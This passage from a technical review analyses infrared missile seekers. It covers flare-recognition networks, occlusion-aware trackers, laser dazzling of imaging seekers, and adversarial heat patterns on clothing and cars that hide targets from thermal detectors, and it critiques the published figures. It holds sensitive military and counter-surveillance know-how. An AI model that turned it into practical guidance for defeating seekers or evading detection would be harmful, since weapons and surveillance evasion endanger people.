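Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a more recent classifier in *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network*. The software cuts each candidate region out of the image, rescales it to 64 × 64 pixels and applies two layers of small filters that respond to patterns in it. The filters come from principal component analysis, which finds, without using labels, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the training images. The software then condenses the filters' responses into 16 features.

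A Bayesian network makes the final decision. This is a set of probability tables, learned from labelled examples, that give the chance of each feature value for an aircraft and for a flare, taking account of related features. With f as the 16 features, the software labels a region an aircraft if

P(f | aircraft) × P(aircraft) > P(f | flare) × P(flare)

The second factor on each side is the share of that class in the training set, which can decide a close case. Suppose a region's features are three times as probable for an aircraft as for a flare. If the training set held equal numbers of each, the software calls the region an aircraft. If it held four flares for every aircraft, the comparison becomes 3 × 0.2 against 1 × 0.8, and the software calls the same region a flare. The proportions in a simulated training set therefore affect the decision, even though an enemy crew chooses how many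 flares to release.

The training images simulated launches from 6,000 metres, with 12 flare releases half a second apart. For the test, Yang and colleagues moved the launch to 7,000 metres and raised the number of flares to 48. The aircraft released them in 24 groups of two or 12 groups of four, with 0.4 or 0.7 seconds between groups and 0.1 seconds between flares in a group. It also turned left or made a manoeuvre the researchers call a "jump", at 6 g or more. The simulator produced 100 mid-wave infrared images per second, each 256 × 256 pixels.

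### What the 94.17% counts

The headline result is a recognition rate of 94.17% over 24,465 images, 3.11 percentage points above an older classifier called TAN (tree-augmented naive Bayes), in which each feature can depend on one other. The rate is

correct recognitions / (aircraft + false alarms)

so it penalises both missed aircraft and flares that the software mistakes for aircraft. According to Yang and colleagues, the software recognised 23,589 objects, "including 584 false alarms". But 94.17% is 23,589 divided by 25,049, which counts all 23,589 as correct. If the false alarms really are among them, only 23,005 are correct and the rate falls to 91.8%. The lead over TAN would then shrink to 0.8 points, unless the same slip also raised TAN's score. Either the wording or the calculation is wrong.

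The paper also gives results for 32 combinations of entry angle, manoeuvre and flare release. The entry angle is the angle between the missile and the aircraft's axis at launch, so 10° is a chase from behind and 160° is nearly head-on. Each average below gives equal weight to the eight combinations at that angle.

| Entry angle | New network, average | New network, range | TAN, average | TAN, range |
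|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 94.1% | 91.8–97.6% | 89.0% | 83.1–94.0% |
| 40° | 93.6% | 91.1–95.1% | 91.5% | 85.2–96.1% |
| 100° | 95.2% | 92.8–97.7% | 93.8% | 85.5–98.1% |
| 160° | 95.5% | 93.3–97.6% | 93.9% | 91.3–97.3% |

The new network's main advantage is consistency. Its worst result is 91.1%, against 83.1% for TAN, but TAN does better in seven of the 32 combinations, including all four in which the aircraft jumps at an entry angle of 100°. The paper singles out that manoeuvre, with two flares per group, as a case where the new network greatly improved recognition. This is true compared with the three weakest classifiers, but TAN scored higher than the new network at both release intervals (95.8% against 94.3%, and 98.1% against 96.9%).

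Shorter intervals between groups made little difference. Averaged over the combinations, the new network scored 94.3% at 0.4 seconds and 94.9% at 0.7.

Range mattered more, though the averages do not show its effect. When the missile approached from the side, the distant aircraft had no clear shape, and recognition was low in the first dozen or so images. At 100 images a second, this lasted only about an eighth of a second, early in the flight. The problem was more serious at short range, where the aircraft's manoeuvre could leave a trail of flares that resembled an aircraft flying straight. False alarms rose at this stage, when the missile has the least time to correct its course.

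### When a flare covers the aircraft

Just after release, a flare may hide part of the aircraft or merge with it into one hot region in the seeker's image. The classifier then has no clear outline to examine, so the seeker has to rely on what it recorded earlier.

Wu and colleagues built a tracker for this situation. It finds brightness peaks in the image and groups the surrounding pixels into patches. For each patch, it computes the distance r from the common centre and the angle θ to the next patch, and uses the product rθ to describe the layout. The tracker compares the brightness and layout of each candidate with a stored model of the aircraft and follows the closest match.

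The stored model has to change as the missile approaches, because the aircraft looks larger and shows more detail. But if the tracker updates its model while a flare covers the aircraft, the model gradually comes to describe the flare. Wu and colleagues' tracker therefore monitors how well the best match fits. A sudden jump in the mismatch indicates that something has covered the aircraft, and the tracker keeps a copy of the earlier model alongside the one it is updating. When the mismatch subsides, it restores the earlier model.

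In the test simulation, the tracker's output steered the missile, so an error changed the images that followed. This is closer to a real engagement than sorting a fixed set of images. Precision here is the share of images in which the tracked position lies within a set distance of the aircraft, and the success score reflects how well the tracked box overlaps the true one.

| Tracker | Precision | Success |
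|---|---|---|
| Original, small search steps | 0.389 | 0.280 |
| Original, larger search steps | 0.446 | 0.302 |
| Search of all hot regions, brightness only | 0.937 | 0.770 |
| Search of all hot regions, brightness and layout | 0.952 | 0.878 |

Most of the gain came from searching the whole image instead of only the area around the last position. Adding the layout of the patches improved the overlap but had little effect on precision.

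When a flare covered the main part of the aircraft, the two produced similar patches and the tracker still drifted to the flare. The simulations also limited the aircraft's manoeuvres to isolate the effect of the flares, which made tracking easier. Wu and colleagues also used real infrared footage, but it contained no flares, and most of the other trackers followed the aircraft too. Their tracker processed 26 images a second, about a quarter of the rate in the simulation by Yang and colleagues, so a seeker would need faster hardware or have to skip images.

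If a seeker loses sight of the aircraft completely, it can coast. *Computationally Efficient Automatic Coast Mode Target Tracking Based on Occlusion Awareness* (Kim, Jang et al., 2018) describes a method that predicts when the target is about to be hidden, keeps the sensor turning at its last rate and then tries to lock on again. Coasting works as long as the target's motion stays predictable. An aircraft that begins a 6 g turn as it disappears is about 7 metres from its expected position after half a second and 29 metres after one second. Combining flares with a hard turn therefore makes the aircraft harder both to recognise and to predict.

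### Newer methods

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) argue in *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared targets based on a spatio-temporal correlation* that an ordinary Bayesian network treats each image separately and cannot represent how features change. They linked the features across successive images and reached a recognition rate of 94%, 3% above a network without those links.

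*Graph-Based Spatio-Temporal Semantic Reasoning Model for Anti-Occlusion Infrared Aerial Target Recognition* (2024) deals with dense flares that partly or completely hide a manoeuvring aircraft. The model infers the aircraft's position from the relations between regions of the image. On simulated images, it improved mean average precision by 13.9% over an advanced existing method, but improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by only 3.1%. When flares hide the aircraft completely, the model predicts its position from what remains visible and from patterns in the training data. That prediction could be wrong if the aircraft manoeuvres differently from those in the simulations.

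*Dual-IRDet* (Luo, Ruan and Li, 2026) again uses the flare's colour. Its network extracts features from a mid-wave and a long-wave image separately, then combines them. It reached an average accuracy of 81.8% on simulated images with flares, 3.3% more than YOLOv7, a later relative of the detector in Westlake's ship experiments. This result cannot be compared directly with the 2023 network's 94.17%, because the images and the measures differ. The lack of a shared test is a weakness across the field.

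The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Those by Wu, Zhang and Luo and their colleagues, and the 2024 study of hidden aircraft, all involved Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Because these are related simulations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate measurements would be.

### From single images to a whole engagement

A missile that records 100 images a second during an eight-second approach has 800 chances to recognise the aircraft. At a recognition rate of 94%, it makes 48 errors. Whether it hits the aircraft depends on when those errors occur.

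If the errors occur one at a time, each lasts a hundredth of a second, so the tracker can keep following the aircraft and the missile probably hits. If they all occur in the last 0.48 seconds, a missile closing at 900 metres per second flies its final 430 metres towards a flare. The software could also be right throughout 94 engagements out of 100 and follow a flare throughout the other six. In all three cases it is right on 94% of images, but the share of missiles that hit could be close to 100%, close to zero or 94%, respectively.

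Errors probably cluster, because a flare that fools the classifier in one image will usually fool it in the next. In the tests, errors were also concentrated at particular moments, such as when a flare covered the aircraft or when a trail of flares resembled the aircraft's shape at short range.

The same error is also harder to correct at close range. Suppose a seeker with a 3° field of view has centred on a flare 30 metres to the side of the aircraft. At 5,000 metres the field is 262 metres wide, so the aircraft is still in view and the software can correct the mistake. At 500 metres the field is only 26 metres wide, so the aircraft is outside it. Even if the seeker could turn and search, the missile would have little time to change course.

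A better measure would be the share of simulated flights in which the missile passes close enough to destroy the aircraft. Wu and colleagues simulated the missile's steering, so they could have calculated this share, but their comparison scores tracking in the images. Where only rates per image are available, the length of the longest run of errors and the range at which it occurred would be more informative than the average.

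### Flares the simulator does not contain

Every learned classifier or tracker with reported scores against flares was tested on simulated flares. The 2023 network's test used more flares than its training did, released at different intervals, but they were still simulated and point-like. The result is therefore evidence that the network can handle new arrangements of a familiar decoy, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a pyrophoric decoy that burns at a lower temperature, or one that spreads into a cloud with several bright patches. Yang and colleagues themselves call for a larger sample database.

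Real flares vary a good deal. *Algorithms for the categorization and identification of IR military signatures* sorts flares from earlier field trials into seven categories according to what produces their radiation. It also warns that neither aircraft nor flares have a unique infrared signature, because hot metal and combustion gases produce most of the radiation from both. Developers could test a recogniser on unfamiliar decoys by training it on six such categories and measuring how often it mistakes flares from the seventh for aircraft. Even a good result would not show that the recogniser could reject a newly designed flare.

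Engineers can test a seeker against real flares by mounting it on the ground or under an aircraft. White explains that such a captive seeker records an almost static moment, without the rapid approach that makes the aircraft grow in the image and the flares spread apart. A simulation includes the approach, but its results are only as good as its match to reality, and White describes checking that match as slow and imperfect.

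Firing missiles at unmanned targets that release unfamiliar flares would combine the real scene with the real approach. But each shot is expensive and yields only one outcome. Even after ten hits in a row, the missile's failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

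## Laser jamming of infrared imaging seekers

A flare adds a false target to the scene, whereas the laser in an aircraft's DIRCM turret shines straight into the seeker's lens. Older seekers find the aircraft's direction from pulses created by a spinning mask, so a flickering beam misleads them with false pulses. An imaging seeker uses the aircraft's position in the picture instead, so the jammer has no pulse code to imitate. It has to hide the aircraft in the picture or put something misleading there.

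Specialists disagree about whether a laser can jam an imaging seeker. *Requirements for laser countermeasures against imaging seekers* (Caplan, 2014) concluded from a model that simple laser jamming would fail. Researchers at the Belgian Royal Military Academy have since tried beams that flicker, form false shapes or upset the sensor's electronics. In China, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* that a laser made target-matching software fail. These results are partly compatible, because a dazzled image can still contain the information needed to find the target even when a particular program cannot use it.

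### How the bright spot grows

Each detector element collects charge during an exposure and saturates when it can hold no more, so its pixel shows the maximum value. A distant laser is practically a point of light, but diffraction and flaws in the lens's glass and coatings send a small share of its light beyond the few pixels where a perfect lens would focus it. That share is too faint to matter with an ordinary source, but with a laser in the sensor's band, even a ten-thousandth of the light may saturate a pixel, so the point becomes a wide saturated spot.

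Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, give a rule for the width of the spot. They apply it to a visible-light camera but credit it to earlier experiments with infrared imagers:

d ∝ (I / Isat)^(1/3)

where d is the diameter of the saturated area, I the laser's irradiance (its power per unit area) and Isat the irradiance that just saturates a pixel. Eight times the irradiance only doubles the diameter, and a thousand times the irradiance makes the spot ten times as wide. A cube root is what one would expect if stray light weakens with the cube of the distance from the centre, as light diffracted by a round lens roughly does. *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* also traced the growth of the spot in mid-wave cameras to the way the optics spread a point of light, in experiments from 2007.

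This makes it hard to blot out a whole image. If a beam saturates a spot 20 pixels wide on a 256 × 256 array, it would have to be about 2,100 times as strong to make the spot as wide as the array, and the corners would still be clear.

The missile's approach also works against the jammer. Ignoring losses in the air, the irradiance of a spreading beam rises with the inverse square of the distance. Between 8 kilometres and 1 kilometre it grows 64-fold, so the spot becomes four times as wide. Over the same distance the aircraft's image becomes eight times as wide. A spot that covered the whole aircraft at long range may therefore leave its wings and tail visible later on. (Air absorbs more of the beam at long range, so the spot would grow somewhat faster than this.)

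The cube-root rule does not always hold. Han, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Research on jamming effect of long-wave laser on infrared detector imaging*, raised the power of a laser aimed at a long-wave detector. The spot at first stayed the same size, then spread, and finally the laser damaged the detector. Damage began at only about three times the irradiance at which the spot had begun to spread. Under the cube-root rule, that increase would widen the spot by less than half. In the 2007 experiments, short high-energy pulses produced a strongly non-linear response, one not proportional to the light. Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024), in *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, also found a non-linear regime, in which the imager switched to a self-protection mode. They add that the effect depends heavily on the contours and contrast of the scene, so a result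 for one target may not apply to another.

### Homing on the laser

Caplan based his model on a surrogate seeker, a mid-wave imager on a moving mount that several groups in NATO countries had used as a common test bed. He assumed a laser about as powerful as he expected to see on an aircraft and calculated the stray light at the edge of the detector array with the missile 1,000 metres away. This light was almost a hundred times too weak to saturate the pixels there. A laser a hundred times as powerful might saturate the whole array, but the centre of its beam would be strong enough to damage the detector.

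An earlier test of the surrogate supports him. The experimenters had to limit the laser's power to avoid damage, and at that limit the saturated spot was less than 100 pixels wide on a 256 × 256 array. By the cube-root rule, enlarging a 100-pixel spot to reach the corners would take nearly 50 times the irradiance.

As long as part of the image survives, the seeker can track whatever parts of the aircraft show beside the laser spot, or it can use home-on-jam, which means steering toward the jammer's own light. Home-on-jam leads the missile to the aircraft because the jammer's turret is mounted there. The pixels in the middle of the spot may all be saturated, but the spot is round and fades toward its edges, so software can easily calculate its centre. The aircraft also cannot escape by leaving the seeker's field of view because, as Caplan points out in *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant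 to laser jamming* (2014), it could not keep the beam on the seeker from there.

Switching the laser on and off would make the seeker keep changing from one method to the other. Caplan argues that this need not defeat them, because the software can run both at the same time and use whichever currently works.

The seeker must also distinguish the laser spot from the aircraft. Caplan suggests measuring roundness, which is 1 for a perfect circle. In a large set of training images, the values for decoys formed a sharp peak, while those for aircraft did not. But the decoys in those images were flares. Caplan assumes that a dazzle spot would look much the same, but he did not test the measure on dazzled images.

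His conclusion also depends on how much light the lens scatters. At the angles that matter for this seeker, published measurements of scatter from one common infrared lens material differ by a factor of 10,000 between good and poor samples. A manufacturer can reduce the scatter by polishing and coating the optics, but a cheap missile may have worse optics than those in the model.

Caplan shows that information about the target remains in the image, but his larger assumption is that the seeker's software can use it. He justifies this by choosing simple techniques that any competent designer could match, and notes that designers can change the software even after a missile enters service. The assumption is plausible for home-on-jam, which needs little more than the centre of a bright disk. Fooling a neural recogniser therefore might not save the aircraft, because a simple fallback rule could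 steer the missile towards the light even when the recogniser finds no aircraft in the image.

In 2014, Caplan thought the next step would be to damage the detector. He wrote that this would probably take 100 watts or more, while DIRCM lasers at the time operated at a few watts. He expected lasers to improve faster than the protection against them.

### Beams that flicker and beams with a shape

The Belgian Royal Military Academy's *Laser countermeasures to combat ‘smart’ infrared imaging guided threats* was a research project scheduled to run from June 2022 to mid-2026. It aimed to find out by experiment what kind of beam defeats an imaging seeker, particularly one with "advanced artificial intelligence and machine vision tracking algorithms". The researchers built their own surrogate seeker, again a mid-wave imager.

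*The effectiveness of amplitude modulation on the laser dazzling* (2022) starts from the same premise as Caplan, that existing DIRCMs work less well against imaging seekers. The researchers switched the laser beam on and off at close to the imager's frame rate. They used mirrors to combine the beam with a representative target, so that both appeared far away to the imager. When the two rates differ slightly, the laser drifts in and out of successive images, much as a strobe light makes a turning wheel seem to creep. The paper concludes that an intermittent beam could make a DIRCM more effective.

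That result concerns the image, and Caplan's answer to on-off jamming still applies, because an image taken between flashes shows the aircraft clearly. The flicker helps only if it disrupts the tracker, perhaps by making the target's appearance change faster than the stored model can follow. Only a test with a tracker in the loop could show whether it does.

In 2023 the researchers addressed home-on-jam in an experiment that the Royal Military Academy lists among the project's publications. A seeker can recognize a steady beam by the simple, round profile of its spot, so they tried to deceive the seeker with false targets instead of hiding the real one. They projected aircraft silhouettes onto the mid-wave imager at the position of the laser spot and varied the beam in space and time.

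They scored the result with template matching, which slides a stored picture of the target across the image and calculates at each position how well the two agree. The usual measure is the normalised correlation

N = Σ(G − μG)(S − μS) / √(Σ(G − μG)² × Σ(S − μS)²)

where G stands for the brightness values in the template, S for those in the patch of image under it, and μG and μS for their averages. A perfect match gives 1 and an unrelated pattern about 0. The Belgian version also allowed for changes in the target's size. The researchers call this AI, but normalised correlation compares images by a fixed formula, and nothing in it resembles the trained recognisers in the flare studies.

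The formula explains why a silhouette can work where a round spot fails. Multiplying every brightness value in the patch by ten leaves N unchanged, so a bright false aircraft matches the template as well as a faint real one. The researchers reported promising results, especially with several false targets at once. A seeker might reject such shapes if it also checked their brightness or whether they grew at the right rate as the missile approached.

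The optics of this experiment would also be hard to reproduce in a usable jammer. On a laboratory bench, mirrors and lenses can make a nearby pattern look like a distant object of any shape. But light from a small turret several kilometres away reaches the seeker from practically one direction, so the lens focuses it to one point whatever the pattern across the beam. To look like an aircraft, the source would have to be about as wide as one. And if the false shapes appear where the laser is, a missile chasing one still flies towards the real aircraft. The experiment is good evidence that shaped light can mislead template matching, but not yet that an aircraft could protect itself this way.

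### Edges and templates in the Chinese tests

Zheng and colleagues, at an optics institute in Changchun, placed a pulsed laser about 50 metres from an uncooled long-wave camera. In each image, an edge extractor first marked where brightness changed sharply, since outlines carry most of the information about a target's shape. Template matching then searched the resulting edge image for the target.

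The software lost the target once the laser was strong enough, which the researchers attribute to false edges. The rim of a saturated spot and the rings and streaks around it are all sharp changes in brightness. The extractor marks them all as edges, so the target's outline becomes a small part of the result.

Template matching can fail even when part of the target is still visible, as an invented example shows. If a template of four pixels has the values 1, 3, 1, 3 and the target appears in the scene as 2, 6, 2, 6, the correlation is 1. If a laser then saturates the first two pixels, so that the scene reads 10, 10, 2, 6, the correlation drops to 0.30, although the last two pixels still match the template's pattern exactly. A program that ignored saturated pixels would still score 1. Caplan would say such a program is easy to write. The Chinese result shows what happens to a program that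 has neither this step nor a home-on-jam mode.

The software failed at about four times the laser power when the target was 1.7 metres from the centre of the laser spot in the scene as when it was 1.1 metres away. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the beam scattering and weakening over distance. But these distances run sideways, from the laser to the target, so a simpler explanation is that the spot has to grow further to reach the more distant target. The ratio of the two powers they report is 3.75, close to the cube of the ratio of the distances, which is 3.7.

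That agreement may be luck. The power settings tested near the two failure points were up to a factor of four apart, so neither point is exact. The researchers also counted the dazzled pixels in each image. Over part of the range, a 19-fold rise in power multiplied the count by 2.8, whereas the cube-root rule predicts about seven. At the highest power they counted more than 123,000 dazzled pixels, though the camera has only 120,000, so either the saved images had more pixels than the detector or the count is wrong.

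The researchers' definition of success is weaker still. They counted the jamming as successful when the best correlation fell to 0.467 for the nearer target, or to 0.542 for the farther one. They chose both thresholds after looking at the images and the software's answers, so the thresholds describe this set of images, and a different target would need new ones. The paper also argues that the method applies to continuous lasers, but does not test this.

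In a second, outdoor trial over about 2 kilometres, the laser permanently damaged two cameras. At one stage, a quarter of one camera's picture was black while the rest still showed the scene with reduced contrast. The blind area later spread until the camera stopped working. A seeker with such partial damage might still have enough of an image to steer by. Other researchers have worked over longer distances. *The experimental study about laser induced dizziness effect of medium wave* describes a mid-wave laser and a missile seeker 14.5 kilometres apart, and analyses images from the seeker while it was tracking.

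### Hardening the sensor

A designer can try to keep the laser's light off the detector or reduce its effect there. Because the width of the saturated spot scales with the cube root of the laser light reaching the detector, removing 99.9% of that light makes the spot only ten times narrower. Caplan cites a material that darkens under strong light and blocks just under 70% of the energy, which by the same rule would narrow the spot by about a third. He objects that blocking 70% would help little against a laser a thousand times more powerful, built to cause damage.

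*Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager* (2019), another study from the Belgian academy, examined a cheaper remedy, shortening the exposure. If each detector element collects light for a thousandth of the time, a laser needs a thousand times the irradiance to saturate it. But the signal from the aircraft's own heat also falls to a thousandth, and a faint target may be lost in the noise. The remedy therefore suits a seeker that is already close to a hot, bright aircraft better than one still searching at long range.

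*Microcontroller-based pulse coding of quantum cascade lasers for infrared countermeasures and communication* (2025), a later paper from the academy, reports that the effect of a modulated laser on a cooled imager depended on the exposure. With long exposures the beam saturated the illuminated spot as usual, but with short ones horizontal bands appeared across the entire picture. The bands arose because many detector elements share supply lines in the readout circuit, and when the laser overloads some elements, the voltage for others collapses. The number of bands could be predicted from the modulation rate relative to the frame rate.

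Caplan's case rests on his finding that too little laser light reaches the edge of the array to saturate it. The bands, however, spread through the wiring, so they can disturb pixels that receive hardly any laser light, and the cube-root rule does not limit them. They also appear in the condition that a designer might choose to protect against the spot. But the bands do not blank out the image. Regular stripes are fairly easy to filter out, the laser's spot may remain visible for home-on-jam, and a seeker with a different readout circuit may not show the bands at all. The researchers suggest using the effect against imaging seekers, but they measured only the pattern in the image.

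An optical filter can be designed to block the laser's wavelength and admit the rest of the band, but the laser may still dazzle the seeker through it. *Non-linear laser dazzling an off-band filtered mid-infrared imager* (2024) tested two filters, neither of which was meant to pass the laser's wavelength. The laser dazzled the imager through both, and more strongly through the one whose band lay closer to the laser's wavelength. Leakage could explain part of this. If a filter lets through one ten-thousandth of the unwanted light, a beam at a million times the saturation level still arrives at a hundred times that level. The paper describes the effect as non-linear, which suggests that more than ordinary leakage is involved. A filter also requires the designer to know the laser's wavelength in advance, and it blocks some of the aircraft's own radiation.

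The academy's list of publications from the project on "smart" seekers ends in December 2025 with a study of how germanium, a common material for infrared lenses, loses optical quality as it heats up. The bands are therefore the latest jamming result on the list. None of the titles refers to a trained recogniser, the specific threat named in the project's description.

### Which tests used a neural network

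Most of these studies judged the laser by its effect on the picture or on simple matching software.

| Work | Sensor | Measure of the laser's effect | Neural recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan (2014) | Mid-wave, modelled | Calculated stray light | Not tested |
| Belgian intermittent beam (2022) | Mid-wave | Dazzling of the image | None reported |
| Belgian false shapes (2023) | Mid-wave | Template matching | Not tested |
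| Belgian filter experiment (2024) | Mid-wave | Calibrated images | None reported |
| Belgian readout bands (2025) | Mid-wave | Pattern in the image | None reported |
| Zheng and colleagues (2024) | Long-wave | Edge extraction and template matching | Not tested |
| Stein and Stern (2023) | Visible light | Answers of a neural classifier | Tested |

In their review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues describe a partial exception. Gao and colleagues compared the features that a convolutional network extracted from images before and after laser dazzling. This comparison measures how much the laser changes those features, but not whether the network still identifies the target correctly.

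Stein and Stern tested how dazzling a camera affects a network's answers. Their camera had a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. A brief flash therefore dazzles only the rows collecting light at that moment, and a series of flashes produces a pattern of bright stripes. The researchers computed which stripes would most disturb ResNet50, a widely used network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The calculation used the network's response to small changes, as in the design of adversarial patterns for vehicles. An attacker cannot know when each picture begins, so the researchers searched for a series of flashes that worked on average wherever the stripes fell.

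With a small laser placed beside a coffee mug and aimed at the camera, the network gave the wrong label in 85% of 254 trials. Longer flashes raised the rate to about 98%, but made the laser noticeable to bystanders over a wider range of angles. In simulations with various objects, the attack's average success rate was 90%.

These figures support only a narrow conclusion, because the test used one real object, one inexpensive camera and one network whose inner workings the researchers knew. The room was dark, so the flashes did not compete with daylight. The paper gives no error rate for the same mug with the laser off, so some of the 85% may not be due to the laser. ResNet50 also assigns a single label to the whole image, whereas a seeker's detector searches the image for objects and can track them from frame to frame.

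The mechanism does not carry over directly to infrared seekers either. The surrogate in Caplan's model exposes all its pixels at once, so a flash would not produce stripes in this way. The Belgian readout bands look similar but have a different cause, and it is an open question whether they would mislead a trained recogniser. The general principle still applies that a neural network can fail on an image in which much of the object remains visible. Failure is especially likely if the network has never seen dazzled images in training, so an obvious first defence is to add simulated spots and bands to its training set.

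### Restoring a dazzled picture

Software that works only on the finished picture can only estimate what lay behind a saturated spot. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (Peng, Fleet and colleagues, 2024) reduces the uncertainty by changing the optics as well. It places a phase mask, a transparent element whose uneven thickness bends light, next to the lens. The mask spreads a point of light over many hundreds of pixels, which lowers the laser's peak a thousandfold. It also blurs the scene, but in a known way. Each part of the scene contributes to many pixels, so some of its light lands outside the saturated area.

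A neural network reverses the blur in three steps. The first removes noise, fills in the saturated area and extends the picture at its edges. The second undoes the mask's known blurring, and the third refines the detail. Peng and colleagues trained the network on simulated images made from 10,000 ordinary photographs, with lasers up to two million times the saturation threshold.

They measured structural similarity, which is 1 when the restored picture is identical to the original. The version that scored highest in simulation reached 0.87 there but only 0.64 in the laboratory. A simpler version scored 0.80 in both and was the best of the 14 methods they compared in the laboratory. The more elaborate version probably did worse there because light bounced between the surfaces of the real lenses and made ghost images that the simulation had left out. It had learned the simulator's optics too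 closely, much as a recogniser trained on synthetic ships can learn quirks of the synthetic images.

The laboratory scores are only a rough guide because they come from two pictures of one scene, one with the laser and one without. The laser was also a hundred times weaker than the strongest one simulated in the published comparisons. The experiment used only red light, and the system restored 25 small images a second, while the surrogate seeker in Caplan's study records more than 100.

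Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, went on to design the optical element and the restoration network together. They used 100,000 training images, covered the whole visible spectrum and added lens flare to the simulation. The restored pictures were 10.1% better than with the earlier mask, but this was tested only in simulation. The paper is inconsistent about how much better the new element suppresses the laser, giving an average factor of five in the text and 100 in a figure caption.

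Neither system has been shown to work in the infrared, where the gap between dazzling a sensor and damaging it may be smaller. Peng and colleagues put the damage threshold of silicon sensors at a million to a billion times the saturation threshold, so a laser can dazzle a camera over a wide range of intensities without damaging it. In the long-wave detector that Han and colleagues tested, damage followed soon after the spot began to spread. A mask that lowers the spot's peak intensity could be more useful there for protecting the detector than for helping to restore the image.

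Picture quality is also the wrong final measure for target recognition. A restoration network fills a gap with whatever its training images make likely, so it may replace a laser spot in the sky with more sky, even if an aircraft was behind the spot. The result can still look clean and score well, because a distant aircraft covers few pixels. The network could also turn a ghost image into something that looks like a target. Running the same detector on the original, dazzled and restored versions of each scene and counting its misses and false alarms would show whether restoration helps.

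## Heat patterns designed to fool infrared detectors

An adversarial pattern changes how the target's heat is distributed but leaves the sensor working normally, whereas a dazzling laser destroys part of the picture. A person looking at the image can still see a car or a pedestrian, but the recogniser detects nothing. Like dazzle paint, the pattern is a high-contrast surface design, but it is calculated using a particular network. Since 2021, researchers have made such patterns from light bulbs, insulation and metal film and tested them with thermal cameras, mostly on pedestrians a few metres away.

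### Computing a pattern

To hide a target, the designer looks for the pattern that makes the detector's highest score as low as possible, ideally below the threshold for reporting. A pattern that works in one image may fail when the person turns or steps back, so the designer averages the score over many images and many simulated changes. The goal, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, formulate it, is to find the pattern δ that minimises

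(1/N) × Σᵢ Eₜ[ f(xᵢ(δ, t), θ) ]

where N is the number of training images and xᵢ(δ, t) is image i with the pattern pasted onto the person after a change t. The network's learned values are θ, f is its score for the presence of an object, and Eₜ is the average over all the changes. These include rotation, size, noise, brightness and contrast. A change of size imitates distance, while brightness and contrast imitate warmer or cooler surfaces.

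Suppose a detector reports a target when its score is above 0.5. Pattern A scores 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, while pattern B scores 0.4 from both. A is better from the front, but B has the lower average (0.4 against 0.5), and only B hides the target from both directions. The average is still an imperfect guide. A third pattern that scores 0 from the front and 0.6 from the side has a lower average than B, at 0.3, but the detector would report the target from the side.

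Adjusting the pattern step by step requires access to the network's inner workings, but an attacker who sees only the network's scores can try many patterns and search near the best ones. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used such a search to arrange warm and cold patches on a person's body.

The pattern also has to be something that people can make, but this requirement weakened the effect only modestly in both studies. In the 2021 study, a pattern with no physical limits reduced the detector's performance by 74.6% in simulation, while one made up of 22 round warm spots reduced it by 64.1%. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023), an unrestricted pattern hid every person in simulation, and a compact patch that could be cut from one sheet hid 93.6%.

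### Turning the pattern into heat

Bulbs and warming pastes add heat to parts of the target. Insulation such as aerogel, a very light porous solid, keeps the outer surface cooler than the skin or metal beneath it. A third method changes the surface's emissivity without changing its temperature. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1 on bodywork with an emissivity of about 0.8.

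A surface that emits little also reflects much of its surroundings. If B(T) is the emission of a perfect emitter at temperature T, the imager receives εB(T) from the surface itself and (1 − ε)B(Tₛ) from surroundings at temperature Tₛ. When the film and the bodywork are equally warm, the difference between them is

contrast = (ε₁ − ε₂) × [B(T) − B(Tₛ)]

where ε₁ is the emissivity of the bodywork and ε₂ that of the film. The first factor is 0.7 for these stickers. The second is zero if the car is exactly as warm as whatever it reflects, and then the pattern disappears however well it was computed. A clear sky is cold in the long-wave band, so film on a roof should usually stand out in the open. Film on a door reflects mostly ground, walls and other vehicles.

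The car tests support this, though the effect was small. One hour after the engines stopped, the stickers' success rate had fallen from 91.5% to 88.4%, which the researchers attribute to a less distinct pattern. The day was sunny and about 25 °C, and a vehicle that had stood under trees all night would be a harder test for the stickers.

### Designed patterns against random ones

Any cover changes how a target looks, so a designed pattern needs to be compared with a random pattern and with a plain cover of the same size. The physical tests that included these controls used two measures, which are not interchangeable. One is the fall in average precision, in percentage points. The other is the attack success rate, the share of images in which the detector does not report the target.

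| Physical test | Measure | Designed | Random | Plain cover | No cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board (2021) | Fall in average precision | 34.5 | – | 14.9 | – |
| Aerogel clothing (2022) | Fall in average precision | 64.6 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 4.0 |
| Real cars, engine running (2024) | Success rate, % | 91.5 | 6.2 | – | 0.7 |
| Real cars, engine off (2024) | Success rate, % | 88.4 | 5.7 | – | 1.9 |
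| Model cars (2024) | Success rate, % | 84.9 | 35.4 | – | 19.1 |
| Clothing designed in 3D, indoors (2026) | Success rate, % | 80.1 | 26.5 | – | – |
| Clothing designed in 3D, outdoors (2026) | Success rate, % | 76.9 | 23.0 | – | – |

The designed pattern did better than its controls every time. But the four studies behind this table share a first author, Xiaopei Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing, so they are not independent confirmations.

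In the bulb experiment, people walked the same route, 3 to 15 metres from the camera, carrying the patterned board, a blank board or nothing. The blank board alone produced more than 40% of the fall in average precision, so a figure reported without a control is weak evidence of the pattern's own effect.

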